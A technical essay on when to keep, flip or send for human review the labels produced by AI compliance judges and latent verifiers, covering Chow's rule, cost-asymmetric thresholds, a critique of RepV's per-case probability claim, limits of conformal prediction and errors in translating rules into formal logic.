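A system that can abstain can send a doubtful label to a person instead of keeping or flipping it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of *c*, and the label has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected loss is *p* for keeping the label, 1 − *p* for flipping it, and *c* for abstaining. When *c* is below 0.5, the system minimizes expected loss by keeping the label if *p* is below *c*, flipping it if *p* is above 1 − *c*, and abstaining in between. This is the binary form of *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in its optimal form in 1970. For example, if *c* is 0.2, the system keeps labels with less than a 20% chance of error and flips those with more than an 80% chance. If *c* is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than choosing the more probable label.

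*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the version of the rule for any number of labels. The system returns the most probable label if its probability is above 1 − *c* and abstains otherwise. In the example with three labels, the most probable label has a 40% chance of being right, so the system abstains.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues partly answer this by showing that classifiers trained for specific thresholds can determine which side of each threshold a case is on without estimating its probabilities. With *c* = 0.2, for example, it makes no difference whether a label has an 88% or a 96% chance of being right, since both exceed 80%,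 but errors near the thresholds can still change the decision.

A verifier can be excellent for choosing which labels a person should review but useless for deciding which to flip. In *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues trained decision trees on vectors from two small open models to check whether a job title extracted from a résumé was really there. They simulated an extractor that was right 95% of the time. Each extraction is a binary label, "this title is in the résumé", so flipping every label the verifier rejects would give the same accuracy as the verifier's own. The last column follows from the published rates.

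| Vectors used | Errors flagged | Right titles flagged | Accuracy after flipping | Sent to a person if the system abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three tokens | 98.8% | 4.8% | 95.4% | 10% |
| Last token | 100% | 12.0% | 88.6% | 16% |
| End token of an embedding model | 100% | 15.0% | 85.8% | 19% |
| Mean of all tokens | 76.5% | 48.8% | 52.4% | 50% |

Leaving every label alone gives 95% accuracy. Flipping the flagged labels improves on that only with the first version, by 0.4 points. The second version flags every error, but flipping all the labels it flags would lower accuracy by more than 6 points. If a person instead reviews the titles it flags, about a sixth of the total, no errors remain among the rest. MacDonald and colleagues intend the method for this kind of review. The figures are probably optimistic because the researchers created the errors by inserting titles that weren't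 in the résumé or leaving the field empty. The published rates are also consistent with only 85 errors in the test.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also uses probes to abstain instead of correct, here when a model misreads text in images. Its best probe improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 7.6% over the best alternative.

### Different costs for the two directions

In a compliance check, calling a violation compliant is usually worse than the opposite error. Suppose a missed violation has a loss of *M*, a false alarm *A* and a review *R*, and the label has a probability *p* of being wrong. If the label is "complies", the expected loss is *pM* for keeping it and (1 − *p*)*A* for flipping it. If the label is "violates", the expected loss is *pA* for keeping it and (1 − *p*)*M* for flipping it. Comparing these losses with *R* gives separate thresholds on *p* for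 each label. The percentages below assume that *M* = 20*R* and *A* = 2*R*.

| Label | Keep if *p* is | Review if *p* is | Flip if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | below *R*/*M* (5%) | between 5% and 50% | above 1 − *R*/*A* (50%) |
| Violates | below *R*/*A* (50%) | between 50% and 95% | above 1 − *R*/*M* (95%) |

Review is worth having only if *R*/*M* + *R*/*A* is less than 1, as it is here. With no reviewer, the system should flip "complies" when *p* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *M*), or 9%, and "violates" when *p* exceeds *M*/(*A* + *M*), or 91%. A single threshold of 50% would be far too high for "complies" and far too low for "violates". *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) discusses the more general case where the cost of a review also depends on the true label, as it would if violations took longer to investigate.

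In the flight-booking audit, changing every "violation" label to "no violation" would correct 121 of the judge's labels and spoil 38, raising accuracy from about 40% to 80%. This easily meets the flipping condition, but the resulting system would miss all 42 real violations. Because the change removes 121 false alarms and adds 38 missed violations, it reduces total harm only if a missed violation is less than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

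Treating the policies separately works better. Mishra and colleagues report that 0% of the judge's flags were correct for explicit confirmation, 12% for return flights, 18% for internal pricing codes and 65% for premium options. Using the values in the table, a developer would flip the confirmation flags, send the return-flight and pricing flags to a person, and keep the premium-option flags. In practice, those values also differ by policy. The researchers weighted a breach of the pricing rule four times as heavily as a failure to mention a premium option. They replaced the judge with fixed checks of the conversation and the booking records rather than trying to correct its labels.

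Which way to flip a label also depends on the judge. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared four language models with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed up to twenty violations for every false alarm. A correction that removes false alarms from ChatGPT's labels by changing "violation" to "no violation" could therefore make Fanar's labels worse.

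### Accuracy before and after correction

No published study appears to report the accuracy of compliance labels both before and after a latent verifier flipped them. RepV reports only the accuracy afterwards. Most of the nearest studies steer the model instead, changing its hidden states to try to get a better answer.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify whether a patient's message describes a hazard that needs urgent attention. Qwen2.5-7B found only 65 of 144 hazards, but a linear probe on its hidden states, trained on doctors' labels, separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards those of the hazards the model had found. At the strongest setting, this recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 the model had found. These counts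 exclude false alarms on harmless messages, and the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards. Other methods did no better. Steering medical concepts in a second model recovered 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed but lost 25 of the 47 it had found, about the same as steering random concepts.

The probe already predicts the hazard label, so a developer could simply use its output, even though the researchers conclude that the model's internal knowledge is hard to turn into correct answers. The original model found 45% of hazards and raised false alarms on 15.6% of harmless messages. The probe's AUROC of 0.982 implies that it would find at least 88% of hazards at the same false-alarm rate.

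That estimate may not hold in ordinary use. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that identified only a message's source would have an AUROC of 0.83, so the probe may have partly learned to detect the style of the invented messages.

Two other studies found errors with probes but couldn't correct them by steering. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering only when a probe predicted an error raised accuracy on 300 medical questions by 0.3 points, apparently by correcting 38 answers and making 37 correct ones wrong. The probe predicted an error at more than 93% of the intermediate tokens, so it did little to limit the steering to wrong answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering corrected none of the hallucinations of seven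 models at any strength tested. Cho and colleagues' steering was slightly more successful. These results are weak evidence about flipping, which changes the label after the model has finished and so doesn't depend on how the model responds to an altered hidden state.

### Re-deciding stored labels

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested correction in a setting close to compliance checking. Their verifiers were language models that read text and had no access to hidden states. A model decided refund and insurance requests under written policies after seeing three similar past cases. On borderline requests, changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, so a wrong label in the records could lead to more wrong decisions.

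The researchers reversed 25% of the stored labels at random. Before showing a past case to the deciding model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they had a verifier decide that case again from its facts and replaced the stored label with the verifier's. They tried DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 as verifiers. Each verifier either judged every case separately or screened the three cases together and rechecked only some of them.

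Without verification, wrong labels shifted decisions in their direction by 15.7 points. The four versions of the verifier cut this shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the researchers' goal of 70%, and the interval for each estimate included zero. The verifiers also made errors. Even when all the stored labels were correct, 22% to 30% of decisions differed from those made with the original labels, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the process without a verifier. The increase over 15% was distinguishable from zero for only one of the four versions.

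These verifiers didn't take the stored labels as input, so their error rate didn't depend on how many of those labels were wrong. Replacing every stored label with the verifier's therefore reduces errors only if the verifier is wrong less often than the stored labels are. The same verifier can improve a dataset in which 25% of the labels are wrong and damage one in which 2% are.

The planned measure counts the verifiers' own errors against them. Yao and colleagues later counted only shifts toward the reversed labels, and the results were better. With random reversals, the shift was 18.3 points without verification and between −2.0 and 5.9 with it. When they reversed the labels of the cases most likely to be retrieved, the shift was 40.2 points without verification and between 4.9 and 9.8 with it. This analysis is weaker evidence because they chose it after the planned one. The test also covered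 only 34 borderline requests, and DeepSeek had helped set the reference labels, which favours it as a verifier.

Showing only the facts of past cases, without their stored labels, reduced the shift to 2.9 points under random reversals, about as much as the verifiers did. It did worse, with a shift of 16.7 points, when the errors were in the cases most likely to be retrieved.

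## What does a stated probability say about one label?

The thresholds for keeping, reviewing or flipping a label apply to *p*, the probability that this particular label is wrong. *RepV* gives each verdict a probability, which it calls a "probabilistic guarantee" and which was 97.1% in the pedestrian example. The theorem behind this figure is correct, but it describes a group of cases, most of which can be much easier to judge than the new one.

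### RepV's theorem

RepV first finds the centroid nearest to the new case and the distance *d* between them. Let *G* be that centroid's group. If RepV keeps the label, *G* is the agreement group, and if it flips the label, *G* is the disagreement group. Theorem 1 gives the probability that the verdict is correct:

P(correct) = 1 − (1 − *F_C*(*d*)) · P(not *G*) / P(within *d*)

P(not *G*) is the share of all cases that are outside *G*, and P(within *d*) is the share of all cases at distance *d* or less from the centroid. *F_C*(*d*) is the share of the cases outside *G* that are farther than *d* from the centroid.

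The proof starts by defining P(correct) as the probability that a case belongs to *G*, given that it lies within *d* of the centroid. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the opposite:

P(not *G* | within *d*) = P(within *d* | not *G*) · P(not *G*) / P(within *d*)

Every case outside *G* lies either within *d* or beyond it, so P(within *d* | not *G*) equals 1 − *F_C*(*d*). Substituting this and subtracting the result from 1 gives the theorem.

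Bayes' rule gives the same number here that a developer would get by taking all the calibration cases within *d* of the centroid and calculating what share belong to *G*. The new case lies at the outer edge of this region, and the proof doesn't show that the share for the whole region also holds there.

The paper also describes *F_C* as the cumulative distribution of distances from correctly classified cases to their own centroid. The proof doesn't work with that definition, because close to the centroid *F_C*(*d*) and P(within *d*) would both be near 0, and the formula would give a negative probability.

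### A case near the boundary

A one-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agreement and disagreement groups are the same size and normally distributed, with means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. A new case at 0.05 is just on the agreement side of the boundary and 0.95 from the agreement centroid.

Among 1,000 calibration cases, about 480 would lie within 0.95 of that centroid, between 0.05 and 1.95. About 471 of them would be agreement cases and 9 disagreement cases, so the formula gives 98%. But only about 11 cases would lie near the new case, between 0 and 0.1. On average, 6.6 of those (60%) would be agreement cases and 4.4 (40%) disagreement cases.

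The exact probability at a point follows from the heights of the two bell curves. If the groups are the same size and have the same standard deviation σ, the odds in favour of the nearer group are

odds = e^((*D*² − *d*²) / 2σ²)

where *D* is the distance to the farther centroid. Here the exponent is (1.05² − 0.95²)/0.5 = 0.4, so the odds are 1.49 and the probability is 60%.

| Position of the case | Distance from the agreement centroid | RepV's formula | Probability at that position |
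|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.1% | 59.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

At the boundary, the label is as likely to be wrong as right, but the formula still gives nearly 98%. (At a distance of 0, the formula's value is its limit as the region shrinks.)

Counting only calibration cases at exactly the same distance from the centroid would fix only part of the problem. A case at 1.95 is also 0.95 from the centroid, but on the side away from the boundary, where nearly every label is right. Averaging over both positions gives 75%. The formula's probability is too high because it includes closer cases and ignores direction.

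The 60% also describes a group, all the cases that the projector would place at 0.05. RepV's reference labels come from a program that always returns the same verdict for the same plan and formula, so any given label is either right or wrong. A probability between 0 and 1 always refers to a group of cases that share some description. "At 0.05" describes the new case much more precisely than "within 0.95 of the centroid" does.

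### The pedestrian case

In the pedestrian example, the plan's point was 1.2517 from the agreement centroid and 1.0975 from the disagreement centroid. The stated 97.1% means that o1-mini mislabeled about 97% of the calibration cases within 1.0975 of the disagreement centroid. It doesn't measure how often o1-mini was wrong on cases near this point, which is only 12% closer to the disagreement centroid than to the agreement centroid.

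The paper shows the spread of the clusters only in pictures, so we have to guess the local probability. If both groups are round and normally distributed in the ten dimensions, with the same spread, and the plan lies at a typical distance from the disagreement centroid, the variance of each component is about 1.0975²/10, or 0.12. The log odds that o1-mini was wrong are then (1.2517² − 1.0975²)/0.24, or 1.5, which gives odds of 4.5 and a probability of 82%.

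This assumes groups of equal size. If o1-mini was right on 90% of cases, there are nine agreement cases for every disagreement case. The odds then fall to 4.5/9 and the probability that o1-mini was wrong is only 33%, so flipping such a label would be a mistake more often than not. Tighter clusters would give higher probabilities. With equal groups, the local probability would reach 97.1% if the variance were about 0.05, but the plan would then lie farther from the centroid than about 99% of the disagreement cases.

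In this example, the model checker's result matched RepV's flipped label. This match is little evidence that the stated probability of 97.1% is accurate, because a label with a 60% chance of being right would also be right more often than not.

### Unfamiliar cases, small samples and new rules

A probability for one label should also warn the user when a case is unlike the calibration data. RepV's formula doesn't do this. If the new case is farther from the centroid than every calibration case, *F_C*(*d*) is 0 and P(within *d*) is 1, so

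P(correct) = 1 − P(not *G*) = P(*G*)

A sufficiently remote case gets its group's base rate as its probability. If o1-mini was right on 90% of the calibration cases, a remote case on the agreement side gets 90%, which passes the 0.8 threshold the researchers used to select training plans. A remote case on the disagreement side gets 10%, but RepV still flips its label, because that decision depends only on which centroid is nearer. With equal groups, both probabilities would be 50%, which would at least look doubtful, but only because the groups were the same size.

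The formula also treats shares estimated from 400 calibration cases as exact. For example, 34 of 35 disagreement cases would give the published 97.1%, but the binomial 95% lower bound on the true share would then be only 87%. The paper gives no such bound, so "guarantee" is too strong a word even for the average.

The researchers assume that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. But the rule in the pedestrian example is worded in a way that doesn't appear in the calibration set. The plans for the drone and the Go2 differ even more from the calibration cases, since the only calibration set the paper describes consists of driving plans. RepV still gave them probabilities above 95% and 90%.

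### When an average is enough

The strongest defence of RepV is that many uses don't need a probability for each label. Suppose a developer accepts every case in the example that lies within 0.95 of the agreement centroid. About 98% of the accepted labels are right, matching the formula. That figure correctly describes the accepted set as a whole, which is enough for choosing training examples, where a few wrong labels do little harm. RepV was used this way to select training plans, and its selection worked better than selection by o1-mini's own confidence.

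But even as a filter, the formula can remove the wrong cases. In the example, it never gives less than 97.7% between the two centroids, so a threshold of 0.8 would keep every ambiguous case. On the agreement side, the threshold would reject only cases beyond about 2.7, which are the farthest from the boundary and almost certainly labeled correctly.

An average is also not enough for a decision about a single plan. Under Chow's rule with a review cost of 0.2, the system would keep the label for the case at 0.05 if it used RepV's 98%, but would send the case to a person if it used the local probability of 60%.

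### How to get a local estimate

A better estimate would compare the new case with calibration cases that have similar scores, using a score that shows how far each case is from the boundary and on which side. The difference between the distances to the two centroids is one such score. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give a bound on the error of binned estimates. If bin *b* contains *N_b* of the calibration cases, and *V_b* is the variance of their outcomes (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one), then with probability 1 − α the true share in every one of *B* bins differs from the observed share by at most

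√(2*V_b* ln(3*B*/α) / *N_b*) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N_b*

With 400 calibration cases in 5 bins of 80, α = 5% and an observed share of 60%, this margin is about 40 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. With 4,000 cases, it is 8 points. Exact binomial intervals are narrower. If the interval for each of the five bins may miss the true share 1% of the time, the interval for 48 right labels out of 80 runs from 45% to 74%. That is still wide, but a user could see from it that the case is doubtful, which they could not see from the figure of 98%. The developer should choose the edges of the bins using cases outside the calibration set.

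A fitted curve gives a more local estimate than bins, but it assumes a shape for the relationship between position and the probability that a label is right. In the two-group example, the log-odds that a label is right are exactly 8 times the position, so a logistic curve fitted to all 1,000 cases would give close to 60% at 0.05. If the true relationship has a different shape, the curve can be wrong no matter how many cases the developer collects. Gupta and colleagues prove that no calibration method that assigns different probabilities to different scores, such as Platt or temperature scaling, is guaranteed to approach calibration for every distribution. Binning can have this guarantee because many cases share each bin.

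### Why no method can guarantee every case

Even with a better formula, a verifier can make only limited guarantees about one case. The 95% coverage of conformal prediction is an average over cases, and a user might prefer that each case's set have a 95% chance of containing the reference label. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that a method can guarantee this for all distributions only if its sets give nearly no useful information. In classification, each possible label must appear in the set at least 95% of the time. For a compliance check, the set would therefore contain both "complies" and "violates" at least 90% of the time. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved the corresponding result for numerical predictions, where the intervals become infinitely long.

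Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that without further assumptions, nobody can rule out a sudden change at the new case. Suppose a method has 3,000 calibration cases, and a new plan and all plans similar to it comply with the rule. Now suppose instead that the new plan and the plans closest to it, one in a million of all plans, violate the rule. The calibration set would miss that group about 99.7% of the time, and the data would then look the same in both scenarios.

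In the second world, the promise requires the set for the new plan to include "violates" at least 95% of the time. Since the method can rarely distinguish the two worlds, its set must include "violates" at least 94.7% of the time in the first world too. Making the group of exceptions smaller brings this figure arbitrarily close to 95%. The set must also include "complies" at least 95% of the time, so it usually contains both labels.

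The result doesn't apply to a case that recurs exactly, because the developer can count how often its label was right. Any text could recur, but a long contract or plan almost never does, so the result still applies in practice.

The limit applies to probabilities as well as sets of labels. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as the probability that a label is wrong. The intervals only have to contain the true probability for 95% of new cases on average. Even so, if every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, their average length must be at least 75 percentage points, however many cases the developer collects. If the chance is 2%, the minimum is 20 points.

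This is because each case appears only once. If every label had a 10% chance of being wrong, we would see the same kind of data as if a tenth of the labels were certainly wrong and the rest certainly right. In the second situation, the true probability for each case is 0 or 100%, so the interval has to extend to 0 or 100% for most cases.

Despite these limits, local estimates can be useful if similar cases have similar chances of error, because nearby calibration cases are then informative. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution is smooth enough, their method's coverage for each case approaches 95% as the data grow. Latent verification depends on this kind of assumption, which can fail when a projection maps very different cases to the same point, making the estimates less reliable.

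### What guarantees for groups offer

A less demanding aim is to limit the miss rate in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. One way is to require 99.5% coverage overall, so that the method misses only 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one tenth of the cases, the miss rate there is 5%. But the higher coverage makes the sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

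Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups that the developer chooses in advance. Vovk shows that separate cutoffs work for any categories, such as men and women, not only for labels. Lei and Wasserman do the same for regions of the input space, which is possible because a region, unlike a single point, provides repeated observations.

Each group needs its own labelled cases, at least 19 for 95% coverage. With fewer, the conformal cutoff would lie beyond the end of the list and every set would contain both labels. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the approach to overlapping groups, such as all plans for a drone and all plans under an altitude rule. Rare groups remain a problem. In one guarantee from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall in coverage doubles when a group is half as common.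 Later work has refined these compromises without removing the limit for single cases, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives in a different way.

For a compliance check, the natural groups are combinations of rule and label. A developer could then say that, under the stop-sign rule, at most 5% of accepted "complies" labels are wrong. This is more relevant to a given plan than an average over all rules. But RepV is for checking new rules, which have no labelled cases yet.

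A case also belongs to many groups, and their error rates can differ. A drone plan under an altitude rule might belong to one group with a 2% error rate and another with a 15% error rate, and both figures can be correct. The smaller, more specific group is usually more relevant, but its error rate is harder to estimate.

### What a formal proof covers

A model checker's proof covers the individual plan in every run that the model of the world allows, so it does not rely on averages. The checker needs no calibration set and checks unfamiliar plans the same way as familiar ones.

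The proof doesn't cover the steps before the check. If the robot's camera fails to notice a pedestrian, the plan can satisfy the formula and still hit someone. Someone also has to translate the English rule into the formula, and the translation can be wrong. The pedestrian formula's missing brackets are one example, and the second driving formula is another. It stands for the rule "Keep moving when it is safe to do so", but the researchers print it as

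F ¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ red light) → X publish velocity

In this notation, F means "at some step" and ∨ means "or". By the usual convention, the formula means that if the road is ever clear, the robot must move at the second step. A robot that waits nine steps for a pedestrian and then drives on would violate it, because the road eventually clears but the robot didn't move at the second step. Putting brackets around everything after F doesn't help, because the formula would then hold if the road were blocked at any single step, even if the robot never moved again.

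RepV's probability has the same gap. RepV reports a 97.1% chance that the pedestrian plan satisfies the rule, but its calibration measures agreement with the formula. Suppose RepV's verdict matches the formula 97.1% of the time, and the formula gives the right answer for the English rule 90% of the time. The verdict then matches the English rule between 87.1% and 92.9% of the time, depending on how often the two errors cancel out.

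Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, studied what happens when language models do the translation. Five models answered reasoning questions in two ways, either directly in text or by writing a formal program that an exact solver, Z3, then solved. These are the accuracies on two of the four question sets:

| Model | ProofWriter, text | ProofWriter, solver | FOLIO, text | FOLIO, solver |
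|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 49.4% | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |

The solver raised three models' accuracy on ProofWriter, where the questions state their premises explicitly, by up to 34.8 points. It lowered all five models' accuracy on FOLIO, by up to 44.5 points. Across all four sets, accuracy rose in 4 of the 20 comparisons and fell in 15. DeepSeek-V3 lost 55 points on another set, ProntoQA, although the abstract gives 44.5 points as the largest fall. The researchers attribute the losses to the translation, since the solver is exact. Current models are much better than these, so error rates are probably lower now.

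One of their test sentences, "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed," shows how a translation can go wrong. A program could require hard work from both math and physics students, or only from physics students. Only the second version implies that a math student who doesn't work hard will succeed. The solver would give an exact answer for either version.

The probabilities of the program's tokens were poor indicators of these translation errors, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3. Ganguly and colleagues therefore had the models write several programs for each question and measured how much their grammatical structure varied. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, but the score is uncertain because o3-mini made so few errors. For Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite on the same questions, the AUROC was 0.54, which rose to 0.76 when a trained model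 combined the signals. Detecting translation errors is thus another classification problem that needs labelled cases and testing.

Translation errors are easier to find and correct than errors in a latent verifier, because each rule needs only one formula, which a person can read and test on a few difficult plans, such as one that slows down for a pedestrian without stopping. Correcting the formula corrects the check for every later plan. But if nobody notices the error, the model checker repeats it on every plan the error affects.
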